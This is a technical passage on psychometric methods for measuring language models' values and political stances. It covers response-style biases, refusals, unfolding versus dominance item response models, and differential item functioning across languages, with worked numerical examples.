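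Although this bias is called "agreement", some models lean towards the low end of the scale, and yes/no questions may also make models lean towards disagreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels such as "valid" and "void" and then in several yes/no forms. In English, the plain yes/no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but a habit of disagreeing fits the counts better. When the question was whether the model *disagreed* with the first label, "no" meant choosing that label, and all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen that label when offered both. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The questions had correct answers and the models date from 2024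 and early 2025, so the direction of the habit may differ in current models or on value questions.

### How agreement misleads item selection

If every item in the pool is forward-keyed, the 2PL estimates θ + s and cannot separate the trait θ from the agreement habit s. The items with the highest discrimination may be the ones where this habit is strongest.

A few reverse-keyed items do not solve the problem. Suppose a pool has 30 forward-keyed and 10 reverse-keyed items, all correctly keyed and equally noisy, and agreement bias causes 80% of the systematic differences between models. After the builder reverses the scores of the ten, any two items with the same keying correlate at some positive value c, and any two with different keying correlate at −0.6c. Each reverse-keyed item then correlates positively with nine items and negatively with thirty, so its item-rest correlation is negative.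 A negative item-rest correlation is also the usual sign of a wrong key, and a builder who flips the ten keys for that reason will turn the whole scale into a measure of agreement. If all the reverse-keyed items show the problem together, a response style is the more likely cause, because a wrong key usually affects a single item.

Software that allows only positive discriminations hides this warning, so the builder will probably drop the ten items as uninformative. The remaining 30 items are all keyed the same way and look very reliable. A response style could also explain why Peereboom and colleagues found a factor in GPT's answers made up almost entirely of reverse-scored items.

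The remedy is to use equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, and to keep that balance during selection, so that the bias cancels out of the total score. For calibration, the builder can fit a two-dimensional model in which one dimension has the same slope on every answer before reverse-scoring, then select items by their slopes on the other dimension.

Adding reverse-keyed items to a value questionnaire takes a good deal of writing. The PVQ-40 has none, because each of its portraits describes someone who cares about something. A portrait of someone who doesn't care about tradition may not measure the same trait in reverse, since indifference to tradition differs from hostility to it. Even in people, reliability falls somewhat as the share of reverse-keyed items rises. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, reversing the order of the response scale on half the items. Nobody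 has tested this, but reversing the scale on every item did not help.

Forced-choice items need the same balance between labels and positions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time. Telling a model that the order is random does not remove the habit, so experimenters have to present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of queries.

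### Desirable answers

Balanced keying does not remove social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. A model that picks whichever answer sounds kind will agree with "I respect others" and disagree with "I get back at others", just as a kind model would. The formula (1 + r)/2 therefore counts social desirability as part of the trait. If models differ in how favourably they describe themselves, the items with the most obviously desirable answers will separate them best.

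Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by making models choose between statements that are about equally desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated how desirable each of 98 personality statements is in an adult, from 1 to 9. An optimization program then selected 30 pairs, each combining statements about two different traits. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by 0.03 on average and by 0.18 at most. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another is "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03. In this format, called graded forced choice, the respondent states on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better and by how much.

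Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 fictional characters with known personality traits. Each model rated the 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in pairs. It did both tasks under two instructions, one to be honest and the other to make a really good impression. The researchers measured distortion as the average shift in a trait estimate between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that shift across the 50 characters.

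With nine models and five traits, there were 45 such shifts for each format. On the rating scales, all 45 were statistically significant and in the desirable direction. With the matched pairs, only four were significant. However, the traits estimated from the pairs were generally less close to the assigned ones, though most correlations remained at 0.5 or above.

Some of the reduction probably comes from noise, because the paired version collects 30 answers and the rating version collects 60. Noisier estimates make a shift look smaller relative to its standard deviation. The study also used characters that deliberately faked their answers, and a model's unprompted tendency to give socially desirable answers may be weaker or take another form.

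### Why pairs need a comparative model

The pairs can be scored by counting how often a respondent chooses the statements for each trait. Every pair awards the same number of points, so the trait scores add up to the same total for every respondent. Such scores are called ipsative. A model in which honesty and kindness are both strong can get the same scores as one in which both are weak. The constant total also forces the trait scores to correlate negatively on average. With five traits of equal variance, the average correlation is −0.25, whatever the respondents are like.

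The ordinary 2PL doesn't fit either, because a choice between two statements depends on two traits. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, gives each statement its own appeal to the respondent, equal to its slope times the relevant trait. The answer depends on the difference between the two appeals. In the version Okada and colleagues used, the probability of answering k or higher, where high numbers favour the right-hand statement, is

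P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(a<sub>R</sub>θ<sub>R</sub> − a<sub>L</sub>θ<sub>L</sub>)/√2 − κ<sub>k</sub>]))

Here L and R refer to the left and right statements, a is negative for a reverse-keyed statement, and κ<sub>k</sub> is a threshold for the pair. Because the slopes differ between statements, the same traits lead to different choices in different pairs. These differences make it possible to estimate each trait on a scale that is comparable between respondents.

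Matching limits how well this works. Each of the 30 published pairs combines two statements from the desirable ends of their traits or two from the undesirable ends. If all five traits move towards the desirable end by the same amount, the two statements in a pair become more or less appealing together, and if their slopes are equal, the difference in appeal doesn't change. The format therefore suppresses faked improvement across all five traits, but it also largely misses real improvement across all five.

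Paired comparisons are acceptable for testing priorities, such as whether a model puts honesty before kindness, but they are a poor way to find out whether it cares about either. A version for values would also need new desirability ratings for each culture where the ratings differ. The builder could no longer calibrate each value separately, because every pair involves two, and estimating several traits at once takes more models than most studies have.

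### Models that decline to answer

Refusals are a problem for item selection because models tend to refuse contested items. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international value surveys to twelve models. Llama 3.1 8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable under all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. These questions are among those that best separate countries on the map of cultural values the study used. Both models are small, and the other ten answered, so the study shows which questions models can refuse but not how common refusals are.

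Many researchers drop refusals or score them as neutral. An example with ten fictitious models and a scale from 1 to 5 shows how these choices affect the variance of two items.

| | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Views, if all ten models answered | All answer 5 | Five answer 5, five answer 1 |
| Variance, if all ten models answered | 0 | 4 |
| Models that refuse | Five | Eight, four from each side |
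| Variance with refusals scored as 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Variance with refusals dropped | 0 | 4, based on two models |

Scoring refusals as neutral reverses the order of the items, so item X appears to separate the models better, although they all hold the same view and differ only in whether they state it. If the same five models also refuse other questions, their responses to those questions and to item X will correlate, and the 2PL will assign these items high discrimination on a trait that is actually reluctance to answer.

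Dropping refusals gives the right variance here only because equal numbers of models refused on each side. If the five models that disagree with item Y had all refused, the remaining answers would all be 5, and the builder would discard the most divisive item in the pool as constant. Standard IRT software skips missing answers, which is safe only if, given a model's other answers, whether it refuses is unrelated to the answer it would have given.

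A neutral category on the scale doesn't solve this. Wachter and colleagues cite research on human surveys in which people chose the middle option because they held a moderate view, were undecided, or did not want to disclose their opinion. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make it less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad changed a question about the importance of God to avoid a refusal by AceGPT-7B, and the new version was the least reliable of their ten questions. For the median model, noise from resampling and rephrasing was 1.45 times as large as the spread between models with the new wording, compared with 0.95 times with the original.

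### Modelling refusal and stance separately

Wachter and colleagues measure refusal separately. Their 105 statements, reviewed by eight experts and peers, cover economic and social issues in the United States, from taxes and healthcare to abortion and guns. The researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5 and the small open-weight Llama 3.2 1B, along with versions of each that they had fine-tuned to lean left or right. The six models responded to every statement 105 times in their own words. Another language model, Mistral Small, sorted the responses into four levels of agreement and a fifth category, "prefer not to answer".

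| Model | Responses without a position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% |
| – left version | 0.42% |
| – right version | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% |
| – left version | 3.54% |
| – right version | 12.56% |

The first stage of the analysis is a 2PL in which the counted answer is declining to take a position, so its θ measures reluctance. The second stage uses only responses that take a position. It fits a generalized partial credit model, which has a threshold b<sub>k</sub> between each pair of neighbouring answers:

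P(k + 1, given k or k + 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b<sub>k</sub>)))

The graded response model gives the probability that an answer reaches a given level, whereas this model gives the probability of each answer relative to the next one. The second θ is the language model's position on a left-right scale.

The most discriminating items differed between the stages. Reluctance showed most clearly on the statement that government should put economic growth before economic equality. The best items for political stance were about state-funded healthcare for everyone and whether the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good. A single analysis that scored refusals as neutral would have mixed differences in reluctance with differences in political stance.

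Both base models scored between their deliberately partisan left and right versions, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid political positions rather than favour one side. ChatGPT 3.5 took a position on only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, which is strong evidence of avoidance but weak evidence of balance. A model can also score between two partisan versions and still lean to one side. The item parameters are provisional, since the 630 runs came from six models, not 630 separate respondents. Both base models are old, and current models may refuse much less often or on different questions.

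The two-stage model needs six parameters per item, compared with two for a yes/no 2PL, and its second stage has the least data on the items that models refuse most. Item selection also has to account for both stages. If refusal carries no information about stance, an item's expected information is its stance information multiplied by the probability that the model answers. For a model that refuses as often as ChatGPT 3.5 did, an item with an information of 1.0 provides only about 0.07. The best items for measuring stance are therefore those that most models will answer but answer differently, which may exclude the most contested topics.

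A builder with too few models to fit both stages can at least check how much the refusals matter. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tests whether a user's stated politics changes a model's answers, compares only the questions that a model answered under every condition. For Claude Haiku 5.5, this left 77.7% of the comparisons. The study then fills in the missing answers with the least favourable ones to see how far the result could move. A builder can adapt this method to item selection by filling in the missing answers to make an item's discrimination as high as possible, then as low as possible. An item that is selected for the short test in both cases is a safe choice. With many refusals, however, the range may be too wide to settle whether an item belongs in the test.

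## Ideal-point and dominance models of agreement

Two models can also give the same answer for opposite reasons. Consider the statement "The law should make motorcyclists wear helmets until they are 21 and then leave the choice to them." A model that puts protection first will disagree because a 40-year-old rider needs a helmet too, and one that puts autonomy first will disagree because a 19-year-old rider is already an adult. Only a model between them agrees. The response matrix records both disagreements as 0. The 2PL can't describe this pattern because it assumes that agreement only rises or only falls along the trait.

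### Two views of what agreement means

The 2PL and the graded response model are dominance models. They treat agreement like success on an exam question, so a respondent agrees if they have at least as much of the trait as the statement expresses. The psychologist Rensis Likert built his rating scales on the same idea in 1932, adding up a person's ratings to get a score.

Thurstone had taken another view a few years earlier. He asked judges to place statements along a line from one extreme to the other, and he scored a person by the average position of the statements they accepted. In this view, as Alzarouni and De Ayala explain in *Assessing Model Fit of the GGUM*, a person agrees with an item to the extent that their own opinion coincides with the sentiment in it. Psychologists call models based on this view ideal-point models, or unfolding models, a term from Clyde Coombs's 1950 work.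 Coombs pictured each person's order of preference as the line folded at that person's own position, so the analyst has to unfold it.

Some value questionnaires, including the PVQ-40 and Value Portrait, ask about closeness directly through a similarity rating. A model that places even more weight on equality than the person in a PVQ-40 portrait could, in principle, give a lower rating for that reason. But most of the portraits describe a strong commitment, which leaves little room for a model to exceed it.

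### The generalized graded unfolding model

The most widely used unfolding model is the generalized graded unfolding model (GGUM), which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin (2000) introduced in *A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses*. It handles yes/no and graded answers and lets discrimination differ between items.

For a yes/no item, the GGUM assumes four hidden responses: disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. The researcher sees only "yes" or "no", so the probability of "yes" is the sum of the two kinds of agreement. If D = θ − δ is the respondent's distance from the item, then

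P(yes) = [exp(a(D − τ)) + exp(a(2D − τ))] / [1 + exp(a(D − τ)) + exp(a(2D − τ)) + exp(3aD)]

which simplifies to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(aτ) × [exp(aD) + exp(−aD) − 1])

- δ is the item's location, which is here the trait level at which agreement is most likely, not the level at which its probability is one half.
- τ, normally a negative number, sets the width of the curve. Agreement drops to about one half at a distance of −τ on either side of δ.
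- a is the discrimination, which sets how steeply agreement falls off on both sides.

Suppose the helmet statement has a = 2, δ = 0 and τ = −1.5. A model at θ = 0 agrees with probability 0.95, a model at θ = 1 with probability 0.75, and a model at θ = 2 with probability 0.27. The curve is symmetric, so the probabilities at −1 and −2 are also 0.75 and 0.27.

Far below δ, the term exp(aD) is close to zero and the formula is almost exactly a 2PL with slope a and location δ + τ. Far above δ, it is almost exactly a 2PL with slope −a and location δ − τ. The GGUM can therefore approximate a dominance model when δ lies beyond the range of the respondents. A 2PL slope for the helmet statement would also depend on which language models were used for calibration. Language models between −3 and 0 would give a positive slope, those between 0 and 3 a negative one, and an even mixture a slope near zero.

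### The lost middle item

Suppose five models score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the autonomy trait, as measured by other items, and answer the helmet statement as follows.

| θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Probability of "yes", best 2PL | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "yes", GGUM | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Item information, 2PL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
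| Item information, GGUM | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The correlation between the answers and θ is zero. The best-fitting 2PL curve is a flat line at 0.60, the overall share of "yes" answers, so a test builder would drop the item because its estimated discrimination is zero. Yet the answers perfectly separate the three moderate models from the two extreme ones, and their correlation with a model's distance from the centre is −0.87. These five answers are about eight times as probable under the GGUM curve as under the flat line.

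The last row shows that an unfolding item gives no information at its own location, because its curve is flat at the peak. It is most informative on the slopes, here about 1.5 on either side of the peak. A dominance item under the 2PL is instead most informative at its own location.

Some US Supreme Court cases are items like this. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne* (2015), the majority struck down a state tax because it discriminated against interstate commerce. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, two of the most conservative justices, dissented because they thought the constitutional doctrine behind the ruling does not exist. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, both liberals, also dissented, but they accepted the doctrine and thought the majority applied it too strictly. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) fitted a standard monotone model and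 the GGUM to 203 non-unanimous cases. For this case, the monotone model's curve was almost flat, as if the votes were unrelated to ideology, while the GGUM's curve peaked in the middle. In about a quarter of the cases, the most extreme justices on both sides voted together.

A dominance model can also misplace respondents. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing members of the US House of Representatives, sometimes voted with Republicans against her own party's bills because the bills did not go far enough. A standard scaling method counted these votes as conservative and ranked her more conservative than 86% of House Democrats. The GGUM placed her and three allies at the far left. A language model that rejects compromise statements because they don't go far enough could be scored as a moderate in the same way.

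### Choices between two options

The terminology is confusing here, because political scientists also use "ideal-point model" for methods with monotone curves. In their models, each legislator has a preferred position θ and votes for whichever of two options is closer to it. If one option stands at A and the other at B, and an option's appeal falls with the square of its distance from θ, the difference in appeal is

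−(θ − A)² + (θ − B)² = 2(A − B)(θ − (A + B)/2)

The θ² terms cancel, so the difference is linear in θ. With the usual random noise, the probability of choosing A is a 2PL with a = 2(A − B) and b = (A + B)/2. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery stress that this holds only when the choice is between two options, such as a bill and the existing law.

Suppose the helmet law that ends at age 21 is at 0 on the autonomy trait and having no helmet law is at 1. A choice between them has a discrimination of 2 and a location of 0.5. A model at θ = 3 is far from both options but still chooses to have no law more than 99% of the time. Moving the options further apart makes the item steeper. Forced choices between two named actions, such as the scenarios in MoralChoice, may therefore suit the 2PL where single statements do not.

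Two conditions have to hold, the first being that the model uses squared distance. NOMINATE, a common method for scaling votes in Congress, instead uses a bell-shaped function of distance, so a legislator far from both options is almost indifferent between them. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's *Online Appendix* (2021) explains that the resulting probability curve can bend back slightly at the ends, though it crosses one half only once.

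The other condition is that respondents compare only the two options. In February 2019, the House voted on a bill to end a partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it lacked money for a border wall, and some liberal Democrats opposed it because it didn't cut spending on border detention enough. Both groups were comparing the bill with something they liked better. Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, model this by giving each vote three positions, one for "yes" and a "no" on either side. If one of the "no" positions moves to infinity, the model reduces to the standard monotone model. On House votes from 1987 to 2022, their model fitted better than the standard model in every Congress, after a penalty for complexity, and better than the GGUM in all but four.

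A yes-or-no question about whether someone should do something is more like the shutdown bill than a choice between two actions, because "no" can mean that the action goes too far or not far enough. Naming the alternative in the prompt removes most of this ambiguity, unless the model rejects both options.

### Evidence from people

Lei and Rodriguez (2026) give the clearest comparison on attitude statements in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*. They reanalyzed 2,621 Americans' answers to ten statements about immigration, each on a five-point scale. A few statements were partisan, such as that all undocumented immigrants must return home, but most were compromises, such as legal status for those who learn English and pay a large fine.

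The researchers compared the graded response model, the GGUM and a new ordinal probit unfolding model (OPUM). In the OPUM, every answer except the strongest disagreement has two points on the trait, one on each side, and a respondent tends to choose the answer with the nearest point. The two sides of a curve can therefore have different shapes, whereas in the GGUM they are mirror images.

| | Graded response model | GGUM | OPUM |
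|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC (fit with a penalty for complexity; lower is better) | 77,064 | 69,431 | 68,591 |
| Item pairs, out of 45, whose correlation the model reproduced | 24 | 24 | 29 |

Both unfolding models tended to separate Democrats from Republicans. The graded response model's ranking of people seemed unrelated to party, and it gave the statement about returning home a weak slope in the unexpected direction. Its single trait may have captured moderation rather than political side because the pool contained so many compromise statements, much as a 2PL fitted to data with two traits captures the trait measured by the larger group of items.

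The OPUM's advantage over the GGUM comes partly from the lopsided curves. On the statement about English and fines, strong Republicans disagreed much more than strong Democrats did. The GGUM's curves are symmetric, so under that model responses to this statement gave no information about which side a person was on. Neither unfolding model fits closely, though. Even the OPUM failed to reproduce the correlations of 16 of the 45 pairs, and on this measure the GGUM did no better than the graded response model.

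This survey is also an unusually favourable test for ideal-point models, because its designers wrote most of the statements to draw disagreement from both sides. Defenders of dominance models reply that ordinary questionnaires contain few such statements, so the simpler model performs equally well. Two results support this reply. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 respondents and 400 items with monotone curves, the trait estimates from the GGUM and the standard model correlated at 0.997. The GGUM correctly predicted 87.4% of the Supreme Court votes, and the two standard models predicted about 87%.

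But middle statements are scarce partly because questionnaire writers have long discarded items with low item-rest correlations. This practice removes most of the items that would contradict dominance models, so the remaining items can't show that those models describe agreement correctly.

These results concern political attitudes and votes. Vista (2018), *Measuring religious morality using very limited poll responses*, is closer to values. It applies the graded response model, the GGUM and other models to four questions about contraception, divorce, abortion and attendance at religious services. It's a weak test of middle items because it has so few questions and they ask for a moral verdict or a frequency rather than agreement with a compromise.

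### Language models on political scales

No published study appears to have fitted an unfolding model to language models' answers to value questions. The human results may not apply to language models, which may agree with compromise statements for other reasons, such as a general preference for balanced wording. Compromise statements will be as uninformative as the item about choosing one's own friends if nearly all language models agree with them.

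Researchers have placed language models on political scales together with people, mostly using dominance models. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 language models to vote on 1,221 bills, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. The prompts told the models to act as a legislator, a judge or a voter. The researchers then estimated the positions of language models and people jointly, using a version of NOMINATE for the bills, a one-dimensional item response model for the cases, and PCA for the survey.

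The results depended on the comparison. Most models looked moderate next to legislators. Compared with the justices, all the models were to the left of the moderate conservatives, and in the survey all were on the Democratic side. The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal in the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes it obvious which side is conservative, so part of the difference may be that the models did not know which side they were voting for.

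A model can get a moderate score because it takes a middle position on every topic or because its strong positions on different topics cancel out. The researchers coded each survey answer as 1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and used the variance of a model's answers to measure its inconsistency. The models' variance averaged 0.60, about the same as that of strong partisans (0.61) and lower than the median voter's (0.79).

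But this measure doesn't distinguish the two kinds of moderate. With answers coded 1 and −1, the variance is always 1 minus the square of the average, so it adds no information beyond the overall lean. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers were on one side. A respondent with 23 answers on each side has a variance of 1, whether they were torn on every question or held strong views that balanced out.

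Comparing positions by topic is more informative. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Middle statements could test this interpretation further, because a consistent moderate should accept a compromise on policing, while a model with strong views on policing should reject it. Middle statements are also the items a builder is most likely to have discarded when selecting by 2PL discrimination.

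### Comparing the two on language models

A fair comparison of ideal-point and dominance models requires statements from the whole range of the trait. The test builder can follow Thurstone and have people place the statements along that range before any language model answers them. The placements show which statements should get the most agreement from language models in the middle of the range.

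The simplest test needs no unfolding software. The builder estimates each language model's θ from the statements at the two ends of the scale, then compares how often the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter of the language models agree with a given middle statement. A dominance model predicts that the middle group's agreement rate lies between the other two, while an unfolding model predicts that it is the highest.

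If the models' traits follow a standard normal distribution, about 92% of the middle group would agree with the helmet statement, compared with 63% of each outer group. The builder would need about 100 models for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at one particular end, and about 130 to detect it at both. With a = 1 instead of 2, the rates are 79% and 61%, and detecting the drop at one end takes about 300 models. These figures assume that θ is known exactly and that the models are unrelated, so a real study would need more models. If the pool has many middle statements, the builder needs fewer models to show the general pattern, because the evidence adds up across items.

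The builder can also fit both kinds of model and compare their predictions on answers withheld from fitting, since the GGUM has an extra parameter per yes/no item. The builder should check the middle statements separately, because better predictions on ten such items can disappear in an average over several hundred. In the *Online Appendix*, the GGUM and the standard one-dimensional model both correctly predict 96% of votes in the 2019–2020 House, although they place Ocasio-Cortez in completely different positions.

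Unfolding models are harder to estimate because respondents on either side of an item can give the same answer. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 to 1,000 respondents with 10 or 20 items. Averaged over these conditions, their own algorithm missed the true location δ by 0.71, and a standard maximum likelihood method missed it by 2.65, on a scale where respondents have a standard deviation of 1. They don't report the error for 100 respondents separately, so their results don't establish a minimum sample size. A few dozen language models are probably too few to estimate individual curves.

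Middle statements can easily be mistaken for measures of a second trait. They correlate with one another because moderate models agree with all of them, but they hardly correlate with the statements at the ends. Factor analysis therefore tends to put them in a separate factor. To check whether there is a second trait, the builder can plot the models' scores on the second factor against their scores on the first. An arch, with the highest second-factor scores in the middle, suggests a single trait with unfolding items, while a shapeless cloud suggests two traits.

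A language model's tendency to agree also makes the comparison harder. A model that accepts every statement has no position on the line, since it accepts statements at both ends as well as in the middle. The usual remedy is to reverse the wording, but this turns a middle statement's curve upside down. For example, "A helmet law that ends at 21 makes no sense" will appeal to models at both extremes. The GGUM assumes disagreement at both ends, so it will give such an item a nearly flat curve unless the builder first reverses the scores. The OPUM can estimate from the data whether each item's curve is upside down.

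A short test also shouldn't consist only of middle statements, however informative they look. A "no" to the helmet statement shows that a model is far from the centre but not on which side. The estimate of θ then has two peaks, so the usual standard error, which describes the width of one peak, is misleading. In the immigration survey, Lei and Rodriguez found more than one peak for 8.1% of respondents with the OPUM and 61% with the GGUM. They advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of middle items. A few steep statements from the ends show which side a model is on, and the middle statements then show how far out it is.

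## Items that work differently across languages, framings and model families

Dominance and unfolding models both assume that an item has the same parameters for every respondent. A translation, a different role in the prompt, or one developer's training on a narrow topic can break this assumption. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that respondents with the same trait level have different chances of giving the counted answer because of their group or condition.

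### A shifted item or a different trait

In a made-up forced-choice item, a roofer with a bad back wants to keep working, and his brother can help him or try to stop him. Helping counts towards autonomy. Suppose the item has a = 1.5 in both English and Russian, but its location is 0 in English and 1 in Russian because the Russian phrase for trying to stop him sounds gentler, so more models choose it. A model at θ = 0.5 then chooses to help with probability 0.68 in English and 0.32 in Russian. The difference comes from the item, since the model's trait level is the same in both languages.

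A gap between two groups' answers does not by itself show DIF. Suppose one developer's models average θ = 1 and another's average θ = 0, and the English item has a = 1.5 and b = 0 for both. A typical model from the first developer helps with probability 0.82 and one from the second with probability 0.50. This gap is almost as large as the one between the languages, but it reflects a real difference in autonomy between the two developers' models. A DIF analysis therefore compares only respondents with the same trait level.

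Translation can also change an item's slope. If the location stays at 0 but a falls from 1.5 in English to 0.5 in Russian, a model at θ = 2 helps with probability 0.95 in English and 0.73 in Russian. At θ = −2 the order reverses (0.05 and 0.27), and at θ = 0 the probabilities are equal. Psychometricians call a shifted location uniform DIF and a changed slope non-uniform DIF. A changed slope is the greater danger to item selection. The English item's information at θ = 0 is 0.56, which falls to 0.34 if the location moves to 1 and to 0.06 if the slope flattens to 0.5.

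### Detection methods

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts respondents into bands by total score or estimated trait, then compares the groups within each band. Suppose developers X and Y each have 40 models. X has 10 models in the low band and 30 in the high band, and Y has 30 and 10. On some item, 20% of the low band and 80% of the high band give the counted answer, whoever developed the model. Overall, X's models give it 65% of the time and Y's 35%, but within each band there is no difference. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

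odds ratio = Σ<sub>k</sub>(A<sub>k</sub>D<sub>k</sub>/N<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub>(B<sub>k</sub>C<sub>k</sub>/N<sub>k</sub>)

In band k, A and B are the numbers of counted and other answers in the first group, C and D are the same numbers in the second group, and N is the total of all four. The ratio is 1 in this example, so there is no sign of DIF. For the roofer item with the shifted location, it is about 4.5 (e<sup>1.5</sup>) at every trait level. If the slope changes instead, one group has higher odds above the location and lower odds below it, so the differences can cancel out across bands and the method can miss the DIF.

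Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. It predicts the answer from the trait, the group G (0 for English, 1 for Russian) and their product:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>θ + β<sub>2</sub>G + β<sub>3</sub>θG

A non-zero β<sub>3</sub> indicates a changed slope. If β<sub>3</sub> is zero, a non-zero β<sub>2</sub> indicates a shifted location. For the shifted roofer item, β<sub>1</sub> is 1.5, β<sub>2</sub> is −1.5 and β<sub>3</sub> is 0.

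A likelihood-ratio test checks an item for DIF by comparing two fits of the 2PL. The first fit uses the same a and b for both groups on that item, and the second uses separate values for each group. If there is no DIF, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. This method accounts for the uncertainty in θ, but it needs enough language models in each group to estimate separate parameters.

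All three methods produce false alarms when the pool is large. In a pool of 400 items without any DIF, a test at the 5% significance level flags about 20. The analyst has to correct for this, and the correction makes real DIF harder to find.

### Which items to trust

Each method needs an estimate of θ that DIF hasn't distorted, and that estimate comes from the items. The analyst must therefore assume that some items, called anchors, are fair before testing the others.

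Suppose four items all have location 0 in English. In Russian, with the average of the models' traits set to zero in each language, three of them have location 1 and the fourth has location 0. If the first three are the anchors, the models are one unit less inclined to autonomy in Russian, and the fourth item is one unit easier. If the fourth is the anchor, the models are equally inclined to autonomy in both languages, and the other three items are one unit harder in Russian. Both accounts give the same probability for every answer, so no amount of data can decide between them. Analysts usually use the majority of items as anchors, but those three items could have shifted together because a translator softened the same verb in each.

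A common procedure, purification, begins with all the items as anchors, tests each one, removes those it flags, estimates θ again and repeats until the list stops changing. It works if most items are fair, but it can remove the fair ones if most items have shifted in the same direction. For value items, it is safer to choose the anchors before looking at the answers. For example, bilingual reviewers can pick scenarios with concrete actions whose meaning is unlikely to change in translation, though this doesn't guarantee that the anchors are fair.

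### The same model in both languages

In human testing, different people normally answer the English and Russian versions. A language model can answer both, which gives paired data. Suppose 100 models answer the roofer item as follows.

| | Helps in Russian | Stops him in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Helps in English | 50 | 18 |
| Stops him in English | 6 | 26 |

In English, 68% of models help, compared with 56% in Russian. A test that treats the two languages as independent groups gives p = 0.08. McNemar's test uses only the 24 models that changed their answer and gives p = 0.014, because models that answered the same way in both languages no longer add noise.

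If each model's trait level θ is the same in both languages and the slopes are equal, the ratio 18/6 also estimates exp(a(b<sub>Russian</sub> − b<sub>English</sub>)) whatever the value of θ, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so with a = 1.5 the location has moved by about 0.7. But a model's θ may differ between languages even though its weights are the same, since it may have learned different priorities from Russian text. To allow for such a change, the analyst has to compare the item's shift with the average shift of the anchors.

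### Translated ability items

The largest DIF analysis of translated items for language models concerns ability rather than values. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 open-weight models the 250 arithmetic problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models a translated version of MMLU in seven. They fitted the 2PL separately in each language and compared the estimates.

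On MGSM, the correlation between items' difficulties in one language and their difficulties in another averaged 0.48. For discrimination, the average was only 0.103, ranging from −0.07 for English and Japanese to 0.28 for German and Russian. Noisy estimates do not explain the low correlations for discrimination. When the researchers split the models into two halves of 51 and fitted each half separately within one language, the discriminations correlated at 0.61. This implies a reliability of about 0.76 for all 102 models, so if each item had the same discrimination in every language, the correlations between languages should be near 0.76.

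A short test made of the items that discriminate best in English would therefore contain few of the items that discriminate best in another language. With a correlation of 0.1, about 18 of 250 items would be in the top quarter in both languages, compared with about 16 if the two rankings were unrelated.

The effect on model rankings depended on the benchmark. Dhar and colleagues chose the half of the MGSM items that were most informative at θ = 0 in one language and used it to rank held-out models in another. The median correlation with the full ranking was 0.96, but random halves did about as well within a single language. On MMLU, where each subject area had far fewer items, the correlation was 0.78 when they selected items with a 2PL model and 0.88 when they held the slopes equal. A test builder who needs one short test for several languages may do better with equal slopes.

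For the DIF test, the researchers used as anchors the 63 MGSM items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, and compared the other 187 with their English versions. On average, 48% differed significantly in difficulty. The share ranged from 34% for the closest language to 63% for Swahili and Telugu. On MMLU, the average was 32%, and the share for Swahili was 69%. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the probability of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

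These counts depend on the method. The test assumes equal discriminations, so a change in discrimination may appear as a change in difficulty. Choosing the most stable items as anchors also doesn't show that those items are fair. The researchers did not test discrimination for DIF because they could not find a set of items with stable discriminations to use as anchors.

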